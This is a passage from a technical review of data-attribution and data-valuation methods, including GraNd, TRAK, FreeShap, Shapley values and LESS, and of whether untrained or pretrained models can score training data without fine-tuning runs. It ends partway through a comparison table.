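The expectation is an average over training runs with different random starting weights. The motivation for the score is a proof that leaving an example out of one training step changes the speed at which any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the length of the omitted example's gradient. An example with a short gradient therefore has a small effect on that step, but one with a long gradient may also have a small effect, because long gradients can cancel each other.

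The first version of "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" claimed that GraNd scores were useful even when computed before training. It claimed that keeping only the examples with the largest gradient norms in untrained networks gave much better accuracy than keeping a random subset, and sometimes came close to training on the full dataset. Paul et al. took this to mean that a random network already holds a surprising amount of information about the classification problem.

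Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, suspected that the score was measuring something much simpler. He had heard the senior author present the work and suggested that GraNd at initialisation might just track the length of the input vector. His argument uses a linear classifier with $C$ classes, $f(x)=\text{softmax}(Wx)$. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights of class $j$ is

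$$\nabla_{w_j}L=\big(f(x)_j-\mathbf{1}\{j=y\}\big)\,x,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{j=y\}$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Adding up the squares over all classes gives

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{C}\big(f(x)_j-\mathbf{1}\{j=y\}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}\lVert x\rVert.$$

An untrained network should give each class a probability of about $1/C$. The first factor is then about $\sqrt{1-1/C}$ for every image and label, or 0.95 with ten classes, so only the length of the input distinguishes one example's score from another's.

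In a deep network the gradient also depends on the hidden layers, but by symmetry its expected length still does not depend on the label. Random initialisation treats all the output units alike, so swapping the "cat" and "ship" units gives an equally likely network, and a photograph has the same expected gradient length with either label.

Kirsch compared GraNd at initialisation with input length on CIFAR-10, using three separate implementations. The two scores ranked the images almost identically in two of them, and the correlation was lower but still strong in the third, a heavily modified ResNet-18 that trains in about 30 seconds. He repeated the pruning experiment with two of the implementations. Neither score beat random pruning, and GraNd at initialisation did worse than random in the fast implementation. However, GraNd scores from epoch 20 performed about as well as the original paper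 claimed for epoch zero.

The cause was a bug in Flax, the library the original code used to load saved weights. Its loading function tested `if step:` instead of `if step is not None:`. Python treats the number 0 as false, so a request for the checkpoint at step 0 returned the latest checkpoint, and the scores "at initialisation" had come from trained networks. Flax's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and her co-authors did not know about it and had not rerun their experiments with a newer version.

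Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper, which now states that scores at initialisation "do not perform well". Their results for early training still hold. They computed EL2N, a related score that uses the length of the residual vector, a few epochs into training and averaged it over ten runs. With these scores, they could drop half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

### Where a label error could show up

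TracIn's self-influence at a single set of weights is the step size times the squared length of the gradient. This is essentially GraNd for one random network, so Kirsch's argument applies, and a wrong label cannot raise the score on average over random weights. But Zhang and colleagues report an AUC above 0.5.

The LDS results depend on scores between two different examples, not on an example's score on itself (its self-score). In binary logistic regression at zero weights, flipping one example's label reverses the sign of its scores with other examples but leaves its self-score unchanged. An untrained network can therefore give useful scores between examples even if its self-scores are worthless, so GraNd's failure is not evidence against the LDS results.

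It also follows that a method can find label errors without training if it compares each example with the others. A photograph of a 7 with the label "1" looks like many images with a different label from its own. A curvature correction can bring this comparison into a self-score. TRAK's self-influence for example $i$ is

$$\phi_i^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\;Q_i.$$

Statisticians call the part before $Q_i$ the leverage. It is large when few other training examples have a similar gradient feature. In TRAK, this feature depends on the label because it is the gradient of the log-odds of the labelled class.

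Suppose a three-class model with zero weights has ten identical training images, nine labelled "cat" and one mislabelled "ship". All ten loss gradients have the same length, so GraNd and TracIn give every image the same score. Each "cat" image has a leverage of 1/9, because nine images share the same gradient features, while the "ship" image has a leverage of 1. TRAK would therefore rank the mislabelled image first without any training, which is a plausible explanation for its results on the ten classes of MNIST.

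The explanation fails for datasets with two classes, such as CIFAR-2. If "dog" is the only alternative to "cat", flipping a label turns the feature $\phi$ into $-\phi$, and the two minus signs cancel in the leverage. All ten images, including the mislabelled one, then have a leverage of 1/10. The same cancellation happens in the influence function, because a single label hardly affects the Hessian of the whole dataset.

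The table applies this reasoning to all four methods. It shows whether an example's self-influence, averaged over random weights, can depend on whether its own label is right.

| Method | MNIST (ten classes) | CIFAR-2 (two classes) | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | Yes, through $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ | No | Above 0.5 |
| Influence function | Only in the three-layer network, through the Hessian | No | Above 0.5, but below TRAK |
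| TracIn | No | No | Above 0.5, but below TRAK |
| Representer point selection | No | No | Near 0.5 |

The influence function gives mixed results on MNIST because the Hessian of a logistic regression depends on the inputs and the predicted probabilities but not on the labels. With hidden layers, the Hessian has a second term containing the residuals, which depend on the labels.

Representer point selection behaved as the theory predicts, but TracIn did not. The theory also doesn't explain why the influence function succeeded with logistic regression or why TRAK succeeded on CIFAR-2. Chance may explain some of these results. One random network can happen to favour the correct labels slightly. With 100 wrong labels among 1,000 examples, the AUC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.03, so an AUC of 0.53 from one draw would be very weak evidence that the score is informative.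 Chance is a less convincing explanation for a large TRAK ensemble on a two-class task, because averaging over many random networks brings $Q_i$ close to one half for every example. Repeating the test with fresh weights and newly flipped labels would show whether the results go beyond chance.

### Using the whole kernel

Other researchers have used untrained networks differently, by working out what a full training run would do if the kernel never changed. Ki, Choi and Chung (2023), in *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model*, did this for a two-layer network of infinite width. For inputs scaled to length 1, the kernel of such a network has an exact formula:

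$$H_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

This formula contains no weights because it averages over all possible random draws of them. An ensemble of very wide random networks would converge to it as more networks are added.

If $y$ is the list of labels, each +1 or −1, then the quantity $y^\top H^{-1}y$ measures how hard the dataset is to fit. Arora and colleagues showed in 2019 that it limits both how far the weights move during training and how large the error on new data can be. Ki, Choi and Chung defined an example's complexity-gap score as the amount by which this quantity falls when the example is removed. Their closed formula for the score can be rearranged as

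$$\text{CG}(i)=d_i\,\big(y_i-\hat y_{-i}\big)^2,$$

where $\hat y_{-i}$ is the prediction for example $i$ from kernel regression on all the other examples, and $d_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $H^{-1}$. The score is large when the rest of the data predicts the wrong label for the example.

Two images with a cosine similarity of 0.77 have a kernel value of about 0.3, and each has a value of 0.5 with itself. From one image's label, kernel regression predicts 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times that label for the other. With $d_i = 3.125$, the score is $3.125\times0.4^2=0.5$ if the labels match and $3.125\times1.6^2=8$ if they differ. This example has only two classes, so TRAK's self-influence has trouble on CIFAR-2 because of its formula. A kernel at random weights can still hold enough information to find label errors.

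Ki and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to 20% of the examples in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They flagged an example when one term of its score was positive, which happens exactly when the other examples predict the opposite label. On Fashion-MNIST, this caught 98% of the wrong labels and flagged 7% of the correct ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 71% of the wrong labels and flagged 21% of the correct ones, so more than half of the flagged examples were correctly labelled. This may be because the kernel compares raw pixels, which can differ greatly even between two photographs of dogs.

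Unlike GraNd at initialisation, the score also worked for pruning training data. Ki and colleagues could remove the lowest-scoring 40% of CIFAR-10 or 20% of CIFAR-100 and lose less than 1% in test accuracy, which was clearly better than removing examples at random. They trained ordinary ResNets on the remaining data, and the two-layer theory offers no guarantee for those networks.

The scores are much less informative without the inverse matrix. Ki and colleagues tested a version that uses $H$ in place of $H^{-1}$, which reflects only the first training step. They compared both versions with the consistency score, which measures how reliably models classify an example they did not train on. On CIFAR-100, the magnitude of the rank correlation was 0.53 with the inverse and 0.24 without it. This agrees with the theory, in which only the inverse accounts for the whole training run.

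Inverting the matrix also takes a lot of memory and time. It has one row and one column per example, so its memory grows with the square of the number of examples and the time to invert it grows with the cube. A million examples would need a matrix of $10^{12}$ entries, or about 4 terabytes in single precision. Ki and colleagues therefore scored one class at a time against a random sample of the others. Even so, a matrix with 30,000 rows for Fashion-MNIST was too large to invert on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory.

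Skipping training did not always save time. One run of the complexity-gap score took 4,388 seconds on CIFAR-10, using four examples from other classes for each example in the class being scored. On the same hardware, EL2N took 323 seconds and forgetting scores, which count how often a network loses a correct answer during a full training run, took 3,322. The complexity-gap score is fast when classes are small. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class, it took 61 seconds, while forgetting scores took 6,675.

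DAVINZ, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies similar theory to whole datasets. It gives a single value to everything that a data seller offers, so it cannot say which examples matter. Zhu and Yoon (2025), in *FrameScope*, write its formula as

$$\nu(S)=-\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\hat y^\top\Theta_0^{-1}\hat y}{m}}-d(T,S).$$

Here $\Theta_0$ is the eNTK at the initial weights, $\hat y$ the model's outputs on the dataset $S$, $m$ the number of examples and $\kappa$ a scaling constant. The last term is the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between $S$ and reference data $T$ that is computed without the network's kernel. Zhu and Yoon write that DAVINZ cuts the computation from hours to minutes and still agrees with valuations based on retraining.

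Later comparisons were less favourable. *Data Distribution Valuation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated sellers whose CIFAR-10 images were mixed with different amounts of CIFAR-100, then correlated each method's values with the accuracy of models trained on each seller's data. DAVINZ had a correlation of −0.44, so it tended to give higher values to sellers with worse data. On network intrusion records, the correlation was −0.20, with a standard error of 0.26. DAVINZ did well on two regression tasks, with correlations of 0.85 for predicting house prices and 0.78 for predicting personal incomes.

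Xu and colleagues found that the kernel term dominated on the classification tasks and the distance term on the regression tasks. Their own method, which uses only the distance, reached 0.90 and 0.84 on the same regression tasks. DAVINZ therefore did well on tasks where its untrained network hardly mattered. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DAVINZ, since its designers did not design it for mixtures of this kind and Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing method.

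In a second comparison, *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) simulated five annotators of CIFAR-10 who got between 0% and 80% of their labels wrong, and used each method to weight each annotator's data in training. Test accuracy was 74.4% with equal weights and 74.8% with DAVINZ, a difference within the margin of error. The paper's own method, which trains a small model on a sample from each annotator, reached 77.9%. On a harder set of bird photographs, accuracy was 52.5% with equal weights and 52.1% with DAVINZ.

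Some of this gap may come from how Nguyen and Nguyen turned values into weights. They passed every baseline's scores through a softmax, which gives nearly equal weights if the scores are close together, whatever their order. They also started all their models from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they probably did not test DAVINZ at random weights.

Like the complexity-gap score, DAVINZ needs a lot of memory because it inverts a matrix that grows with the square of the number of examples. Its kernel also comes from an actual network, which requires computing a gradient for every example. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so one gradient takes about 45 megabytes in single precision, and keeping the gradients of 1,000 images in memory would take 45 gigabytes. TRAK avoids this by randomly projecting each gradient to a smaller size, which was 512 numbers in Zhang and colleagues' image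 experiments.

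## Can a kernel from the pretrained model replace fine-tuning runs?

The kernel argument is most convincing for fine-tuning with prompts, where the pretrained model's gradients change least. Wang and colleagues relied on it in FreeShap, a method for estimating a score called the Shapley value. Computing that score by fine-tuning would take an impractical number of runs.

### The Shapley value and its price

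A leave-one-out score measures what an example adds to all the others. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a cooperative game, averages what the example adds to every possible subset of the others. If $U(S)$ is the test accuracy of a model trained on the subset $S$, the value of example $i$ among $n$ examples is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\ \underset{|S|=k,\ i\notin S}{\text{average}}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big].$$

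Every subset size gets equal weight, so an example's effect on a model trained on ten examples counts as much as its effect on a model trained on thousands.

An equivalent definition is easier to compute. Suppose we add the examples to the training set one at a time in random order, retrain after each addition, and credit the change in accuracy to the newest example. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. This handles duplicates because each of two identical photographs comes before the other in half of the orders, so they share the credit.

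With 500 examples there are $2^{500}$ subsets, so people sample a few hundred random orders instead. Even 200 orders of 500 examples require 100,000 fine-tuning runs. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) projects that 100 training runs on HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 records of which chatbot answers people preferred, would take more than 2,600 hours on an A100 graphics card, or about 26 hours each. A single random order would need 160,800 runs of about half that length on average, or roughly two million hours in total.

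### One matrix for every subset

FreeShap replaces each fine-tuning run with kernel regression:

1. Compute the pretrained model's output gradients for all training and test examples, with the task's prompt attached, and store their inner products in one eNTK matrix.
2. Put the training examples in a random order.
3. For the first $k$ examples in that order, call them $S$, pick out their rows and columns of the matrix and predict the test labels with $f_S(x)=K(x,S)\,K(S,S)^{-1}\,y_S$.
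4. Credit the change in test accuracy to the $k$-th example.
5. Repeat for 200 random orders and average.

The kernel value of two examples does not depend on the rest of the training set, so a new subset needs no new gradients.

The formula in step 3 leaves out the pretrained model's outputs, which the kernel formula for a trained network includes. The kernel predictor therefore starts from zero, even though a prompted model can often do part of the task before fine-tuning. This omission probably matters most for very small subsets.

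Wang and colleagues added three shortcuts. First, they update the inverse of a $k\times k$ matrix from the previous step, which takes on the order of $k^2$ operations instead of the $k^3$ needed to invert it from scratch. On 5,000 SST-2 reviews, scores with and without this shortcut had a correlation of 0.998. Second, they stop working through an order once new examples hardly change the accuracy, and give the remaining examples zero credit. Third, they compute the kernel for one class's output and use it for all classes, because the full eNTK has a row for every combination of example and class. On SST-2, the shared kernel agreed with real fine-tuning about as well as separate kernels did.

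### An example with three reviews

Suppose the training set contains two positive film reviews, A and B, and one negative review, C, and the test review is positive. Each review has a kernel value of 1 with itself. A and B have a value of 0.5 with each other and 0 with C. The test review has a value of 0.6 with A, 0.6 with B and 0.7 with C. Positive reviews are labeled +1 and negative reviews −1, so the prediction is correct if the output is above zero.

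| Training subset | Output for the test review | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| A | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | Yes |
| C | −0.7 | No |
| A, B | 0.8 | Yes |
| A, C | −0.1 | No |
| B, C | −0.1 | No |
| A, B, C | 0.1 | Yes |

The three reviews can be added in six orders. A turns a wrong prediction into a correct one in four of them, and so does B. C turns a correct prediction into a wrong one in the two where it comes directly after the first positive review. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B and −1/3 for C. C's leave-one-out score is zero, because a model with both A and B gets the test review right with or without C. The leave-one-out score would not reveal a mistake in C's label.

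FreeShap differs from taking raw gradient products at the pretrained weights. In the same example, with squared loss and initial outputs of zero, those products give A and B scores of 0.6 each and C a score of −0.7, for a total of 0.5. The kernel predictor gives 0.1 because the inverse matrix accounts for the overlap between A and B. The predictor fits the labels of the whole subset, so the target dataset enters the calculation much as it would in training, even though no network weights change. If FreeShap works well, that is only weak evidence that raw gradient products from a pretrained model would too.

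### Agreement with real fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues compared FreeShap with Shapley values from real fine-tuning runs of BERT, an early language model from Google. They used two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and MR, and two sentence-pair tasks, MRPC and RTE. In MRPC the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in RTE it judges whether one follows from the other. The baseline, gradient Shapley, uses real training but limits each run to one epoch. The table gives rank correlations with the fine-tuning Shapley values for 50 examples, averaged over three trials.

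| Dataset | FreeShap, 500 training examples | Gradient Shapley, 500 | FreeShap, 1,000 | Gradient Shapley, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| MR | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| MRPC | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| RTE | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Kernel regression beats one epoch of fine-tuning, even though it doesn't train the model, because it fits the subset completely. One epoch on a subset of 16 reviews is a single step at the batch size used for full fine-tuning.

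FreeShap's correlation fell on three of the four datasets when the training set doubled. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, because individual values shrink as the dataset grows and they still used only 200 random orders. Another possible explanation is that the kernel becomes less accurate as fine-tuning on more data moves the weights further. Computing the fine-tuning values twice, with different random orders, would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Wang and colleagues also froze the first eight of BERT's 12 layers in these runs, so the results may not apply to fine-tuning the whole model.

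They also report a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracies of kernel regression and fine-tuning as the training set grew from one example to 1,000. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any learning method becomes more accurate with more data.

### What the scores are good for

One of Wang and colleagues' main arguments for the Shapley value is that its sign is more stable than that of a leave-one-out score. They placed each of 50 examples in five different training sets and counted how often its score changed sign. With 500 MR reviews, 98% of leave-one-out scores changed sign at least once, compared with 18% of FreeShap scores. But leave-one-out did better on SST-2 with 1,000 reviews (38% against 50%). One changed prediction on the 872-review SST-2 test set moves the accuracy by 0.0011, which is about the size of a typical leave-one-out score, so the score's sign flips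 easily.

The evidence that FreeShap explains individual predictions well consists of examples. For the test review "a quiet, pure, elliptical film", FreeShap ranked "a funny little film" as the most helpful training example, while the influence function picked "goes down easy", which has a negative label. FreeShap's choice looks more sensible, but readers would probably prefer it even if the method only matched similar wording.

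Wang and colleagues then removed training data in steps of 10% and retrained BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy generally fell faster when they removed the examples with the highest FreeShap scores than when they removed those ranked highest by the influence function, TracIn or representer point selection. Removing the lowest-scoring examples improved accuracy on three of the four datasets. But they used the same test examples to compute the scores and to measure accuracy, which favours any method that directly estimates accuracy on those examples.

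The data selection experiment avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on separate reviews. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on MR rose after fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples.

| Method | BERT, top 2% | BERT, top 10% | Llama 2, top 2% | Llama 2, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeShap | 19.5 | 22.2 | 8.2 | 24.6 |
| TracIn | 13.7 | 19.7 | 6.4 | 20.9 |
| Influence function | 2.7 | 7.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
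| Random | 19.7 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 19.5 |

Random selection is a strong competitor. It matched FreeShap on BERT at 2%, and at 8% it gained 20.2 points, against FreeShap's 21.7. Its gain fell to 15.3 points at 10%, probably through bad luck, so FreeShap's lead there is probably overstated. FreeShap was not clearly better at choosing what to discard. After removing the lowest-scoring 10%, BERT lost 1.2 points with FreeShap, 1.1 with TracIn and 0.7 with representer point selection. Wang and colleagues suspect that stopping each order early makes the scores reflect small training sets, while choosing what to discard involves large ones.

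FreeShap was most reliable at finding wrong labels. Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, then inspected the examples starting with the lowest scores. FreeShap found the errors sooner than the other methods in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, and about as soon in the eighth. It also worked well on MNLI, where Malladi and colleagues had found the kernel a poor substitute for fine-tuning. A kernel may not need to match fine-tuning closely to detect an example whose label disagrees with those of its neighbours.

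These experiments omit an important baseline, nearest-neighbour methods, which can estimate Shapley values from a pretrained model's last-layer representations without computing gradients. Wang and colleagues excluded them, citing evidence that last-layer methods work poorly for language models. It is therefore unclear how much of FreeShap's success comes from the eNTK.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan et al., 2026) explains why selecting data by Shapley value can work badly even when the values are exact. A training example's single score does not show which test examples it helps with, so the highest-scoring examples may all be near-copies of each other or belong to one class. The paper instead computes a separate Shapley value for each validation example, which takes no extra training because accuracy is already an average over those examples.

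For a single validation example, the sum of the Shapley values in a subset tends to show whether the model will get it right. In the case of the three reviews, every subset with a correct prediction has a sum of at least 2/3, and every other subset has a sum of at most 1/3. Tian and colleagues' method, NASH, greedily selects data to maximise

$$\sum_v -\exp\big(-\lambda\,\hat u_v(M)\big),$$

where $\hat u_v(M)$ is the sum for validation example $v$ over the selected set $M$ and $\lambda$ is a constant. The exponential makes further help for an example that already has a high sum worth very little. Using FreeShap scores for BERT and Llama 2, NASH beat picking the highest Shapley values at every selection size. Ordinary Shapley selection improved as Tian and colleagues added more wrong labels, which fits FreeShap's strength at finding them.

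### Running time and larger models

Once the eNTK has been computed, the compute needed for kernel regression does not depend on the size of the model. Wang and colleagues found that FreeShap was slower on Llama 2 than on BERT at first, because the gradients took longer, but could become faster on larger datasets because more of the random orders stopped early. They attribute this to the better representations of the "LoRA-finetuned" Llama 2. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, which suggests that the Llama 2 kernel may have come from a model already trained on the task. If so, the Llama 2 results are not evidence about whether fine-tuning can be skipped.

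The number of examples is a harder limit. Wang and colleagues used up to 25,000 SST-2 reviews, for which one kernel matrix in single precision takes 2.5 gigabytes. For the 160,800 records of HH-RLHF, it would take about 103 gigabytes. Even with the faster inversion, each full random order requires about eight times as much computation when the dataset doubles.

### Extending the idea to generated text

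FreeShap works for classification, where a prompted model chooses between a few words. Wang and colleagues left text generation to future work because a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If every token in Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 counted as a class, the full eNTK for 1,000 examples would have 32 million rows for a single position in the answer. Text generation would also need a metric other than accuracy, since there are usually many good answers.

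The kernel surrogate models of Zhang and colleagues come closest to extending the approach. They also use gradients in place of retraining, with language models of up to 34 billion weights. A kernel compares the training subsets with one another, so the method can represent tasks that matter only in combination. But the method scores whole training tasks instead of single examples. Several of the tests also concern in-context learning, where the model reads examples in its prompt without fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about whether the method can replace fine-tuning runs.

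*Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) values whole datasets for tasks that include instruction following and reasoning. Its formula adds the model's loss and the share of data that is real rather than synthetic to the eNTK and distance terms of DAVINZ. The theory behind the formula assumes a network with a single output between 0 and 1, unlike a language model writing an answer. The paper reports correlations with the true values up to about 20 times those of the baselines, but such a ratio can be large simply because a baseline's correlation is close to zero.

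Other methods for generative models don't use gradients. *For-Value* (2025), for example, scores fine-tuning data for language and vision-language models using only forward passes. Its most accurate competitor, the gradient-based method HyperINF, took about six hours on a model with 32 billion weights.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* also uses forward passes, 16 per record. Processing all of HH-RLHF took 9.7 A100-hours, plus 8,500 calls to a larger language model to judge the most suspicious cases. Scoring the same records with TracIn at three checkpoints would take a projected 100.5 hours. However, the strongest baseline, each record's loss after 600 steps of training on the preference data, ranked contradictory records somewhat better than the training-free score did.

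## Can a pretrained model choose fine-tuning data before it is fine-tuned?

FreeShap needs a kernel over all the training examples and works only for classification. A simpler method is to score every candidate once with the pretrained model's gradients and fine-tune on the highest-scoring ones. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked about as well as scoring with a model that had already been fine-tuned. In an earlier and much larger experiment on instruction data, this method was hardly better than choosing at random.

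### GPT-2 and WikiText-2

Zhang and colleagues started with 4,656 training passages from WikiText-2. They used TRAK to score how much each passage helps GPT-2 predict an evaluation set, once with the pretrained model and once with the fine-tuned model. For each set of scores, they kept the highest-scoring 60% of passages, fine-tuned a fresh copy of pretrained GPT-2 on them, and tracked its loss on the evaluation set. For comparison, they did the same with random scores.

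Selecting data with either the pretrained or the fine-tuned model gave a lower evaluation loss than selecting it at random, and the two models' selections did about equally well. This is the most practical result in the paper, because anyone can download pretrained GPT-2 and compute attribution scores before fine-tuning.

The test was fairly easy to pass, though. The scoring targeted the same passages used to measure the loss, which gives both selections an advantage over random data. Keeping 60% of the data also hides differences between good and bad scores, since even a random 60% contains most of the best passages.

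In a simple model where the usefulness of the passages follows a bell curve and the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with usefulness, keeping the top 60% raises average usefulness by $0.64\rho$ standard deviations, while keeping the top 5% raises it by $2.06\rho$. If one scoring model has a correlation of 0.5 and another has 0.3, the average usefulness of their selections differs by 0.13 standard deviations at 60% and by 0.41 at 5%. Two scoring models can therefore produce similar loss curves at 60% even if their scores differ in quality.

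The LDS values mentioned earlier, 0.1821 for pretrained GPT-2 and 0.1613 for fine-tuned GPT-2, do not depend on how much data is kept, but Zhang and colleagues give no error bars. Their experiments with proxy models include another fine-tuned GPT-2 scoring for the same target with nominally identical settings, and its LDS was 0.1689. If the difference between 0.1613 and 0.1689 is ordinary variation, and the pretrained model's LDS varies just as much, then chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the pretrained and fine-tuned models about one time in four. Two runs are too few to estimate variation reliably, but the figures clearly do not establish that the pretrained model is better, though they suggest that it is not much worse.

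Even a tie is a little surprising, because TRAK normally averages over several trained models, and Zhang and colleagues list five for GPT-2. There is only one public pretrained GPT-2 of this size, so the pretrained scores cannot have been averaged over differently trained models. The kernel argument could explain the tie. If fine-tuning barely changes the gradients, five fine-tuned copies of the same model will have nearly the same gradients, and averaging over them will add little.

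### How LESS scores an instruction

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports the contrary result for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on requests paired with good answers. Given a few examples of a target skill, the method looks for the 5% of a large data pool that will teach that skill best.

The pool held about 270,000 examples. Of these, 200,000 came from FLAN V2 and CoT, two collections built from existing language datasets, and people wrote the other 71,000 or so for the Dolly and Open Assistant datasets. Xia and colleagues tested the selections on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TyDiQA has questions about short passages in several languages, and BBH has difficult reasoning problems. They gave the method 285 MMLU questions, 69 BBH problems and only nine TyDiQA questions as examples.

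The LESS score is a modified version of TracIn. One modification accounts for the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, $m$ for recent gradients and $v$ for their squares, and moves the weights against

$$\Gamma(z,\theta)=\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and both averages include the gradient of the new example $z$. Dividing by $\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$ keeps the steps moderate for weights whose gradients are usually large. LESS uses $\Gamma$ in place of the training example's gradient.

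The other modification deals with the length of the answers. An example's gradient is an average over the tokens of its answer, and the gradients of long answers tend to be smaller. Dot products therefore favour short answers, which made the selected data markedly worse. LESS uses the cosine instead, which compares only the directions of the two vectors:

$$\text{LESS}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla L(z',\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big).$$

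Here $z'$ is a target example, $\theta_i$ are the weights after epoch $i$, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch.

The formula has a circular requirement. Its checkpoints should come from training on the selected data, but nobody can select the data without the checkpoints. Xia and colleagues avoid the problem with a warmup:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs. Save the weights and Adam's averages after each epoch.
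2. At each checkpoint, compute $\Gamma$ for every example in the pool and randomly project it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute the gradients of the target examples and average them within each subtask, such as one language or one subject.
4. Score each example in the pool against every subtask and keep its highest score.
5. Fine-tune the target model on the 5% of the pool with the highest scores.

### With and without warmup

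To test whether the warmup is necessary, Xia and colleagues also computed scores without it on Llama-2-7B, a Meta language model with seven billion weights, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already tuned for conversation on other data. The table gives the benchmark results after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on each selection.

| How the 5% was chosen | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
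| At random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Gradients of the base model | 46.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Gradients of the chat model | 47.9 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 46.2 |
| LESS, warmup on 5% of the pool | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
| LESS, warmup on 25% | 51.3 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 49.9 |
| LESS, warmup on 100% | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

Selecting data with the base model's gradients raised scores by an average of only 0.2 points over random selection. Scores were lower than with random selection on TyDiQA and 0.9 points higher on BBH, which is about a third of the gain after a 5% warmup. The random-selection scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points across seeds, so the BBH gain could be a small real benefit or chance.

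Word matching is a harder baseline to beat than random selection. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, averaged 46.7. Computing 270,000 gradients on the base model would have wasted compute for this pool.

Llama-2-7B averaged 43.4 without fine-tuning and 49.6 after fine-tuning on the whole pool. A 5% warmup was therefore enough to select data that worked about as well as the full pool. Most of the benefit came from this short warmup. Extending it to the whole pool added 1.2 points, but required training the model on all the data that the scores were supposed to filter.

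The chat model's result suggests that instruction tuning on other data does not replace a warmup on the pool itself. However, Xia and colleagues put the pool into a different conversation format from the one Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on. The pool may therefore have been nearly as unfamiliar to the chat model as to the base model.

### What else the warmup changed

The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the scores with and without warmup used different formulas. Adam's running averages build up only as the optimiser takes steps, so Xia and colleagues used plain gradients for the base and chat models, which had no warmup.

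Adam's first step can be computed, but it contains little information. Adam rescales its averages to correct for starting at zero, so after one step $m$ equals the gradient $g$ and $v$ equals $g^2$. Leaving out the tiny constant, the update for each weight is $g/|g|$, which is 1 or −1, so all the weights move by the same amount and differ only in direction.

Xia and colleagues compared the three possible formulas after a warmup on the whole pool. Adam's updates averaged 50.5, plain gradients 49.7 and signs alone 47.8. Plain gradients gained 3.5 points when the weights came from a trained model instead of the base model. The further 0.8 points from Adam's updates may be noise, since another run in the paper with nominally the same settings as the 50.5 run averaged 49.7. The missing Adam averages are probably not the main reason the base model's scores did badly.

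LoRA introduces another difference. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_B L=G A^\top,\qquad \nabla_A L=B^\top G.$$

LoRA normally starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. With $B=0$, the gradient for $A$ is zero for every example. If the matrices were single numbers, $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, a gradient of 4 for the combined weight would give a gradient of $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ for $b$ and $4 \times 0 = 0$ for $a$. When the adapted weight matrices are square, as they were in Llama-2-7B, $A$ and $B$ have the same number of entries, so half of the entries in a new adapter's gradient are zero.

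The other half is still informative, because multiplying $G$ by the random matrix $A^\top$ is a random projection like TRAK's. A fresh adapter therefore gives a coarser version of the full model's gradients, and its zeros alone should not reduce good scores to chance level. After a warmup, $B^\top G$ measures the gradient along directions that the adapter learned from the pool. Part of the warmup's benefit may come from these directions rather than from a change in the full model's gradients. Comparing full-model gradients before and after the warmup would separate the two effects.

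The number of checkpoints matters more than the choice of formula. LESS normally adds up scores from four checkpoints, while a base model provides only one. With one warmup checkpoint, LESS averaged 47.8, which is 1.6 points above the base model and 1.5 below the default. About half of the benefit therefore disappears when both methods use a single set of weights. The remaining 1.6-point difference is the closest the paper comes to a fair comparison, although it still includes any effect of Adam and LoRA.

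### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | GPT-2 experiment | LESS experiment |
|---|---|---|
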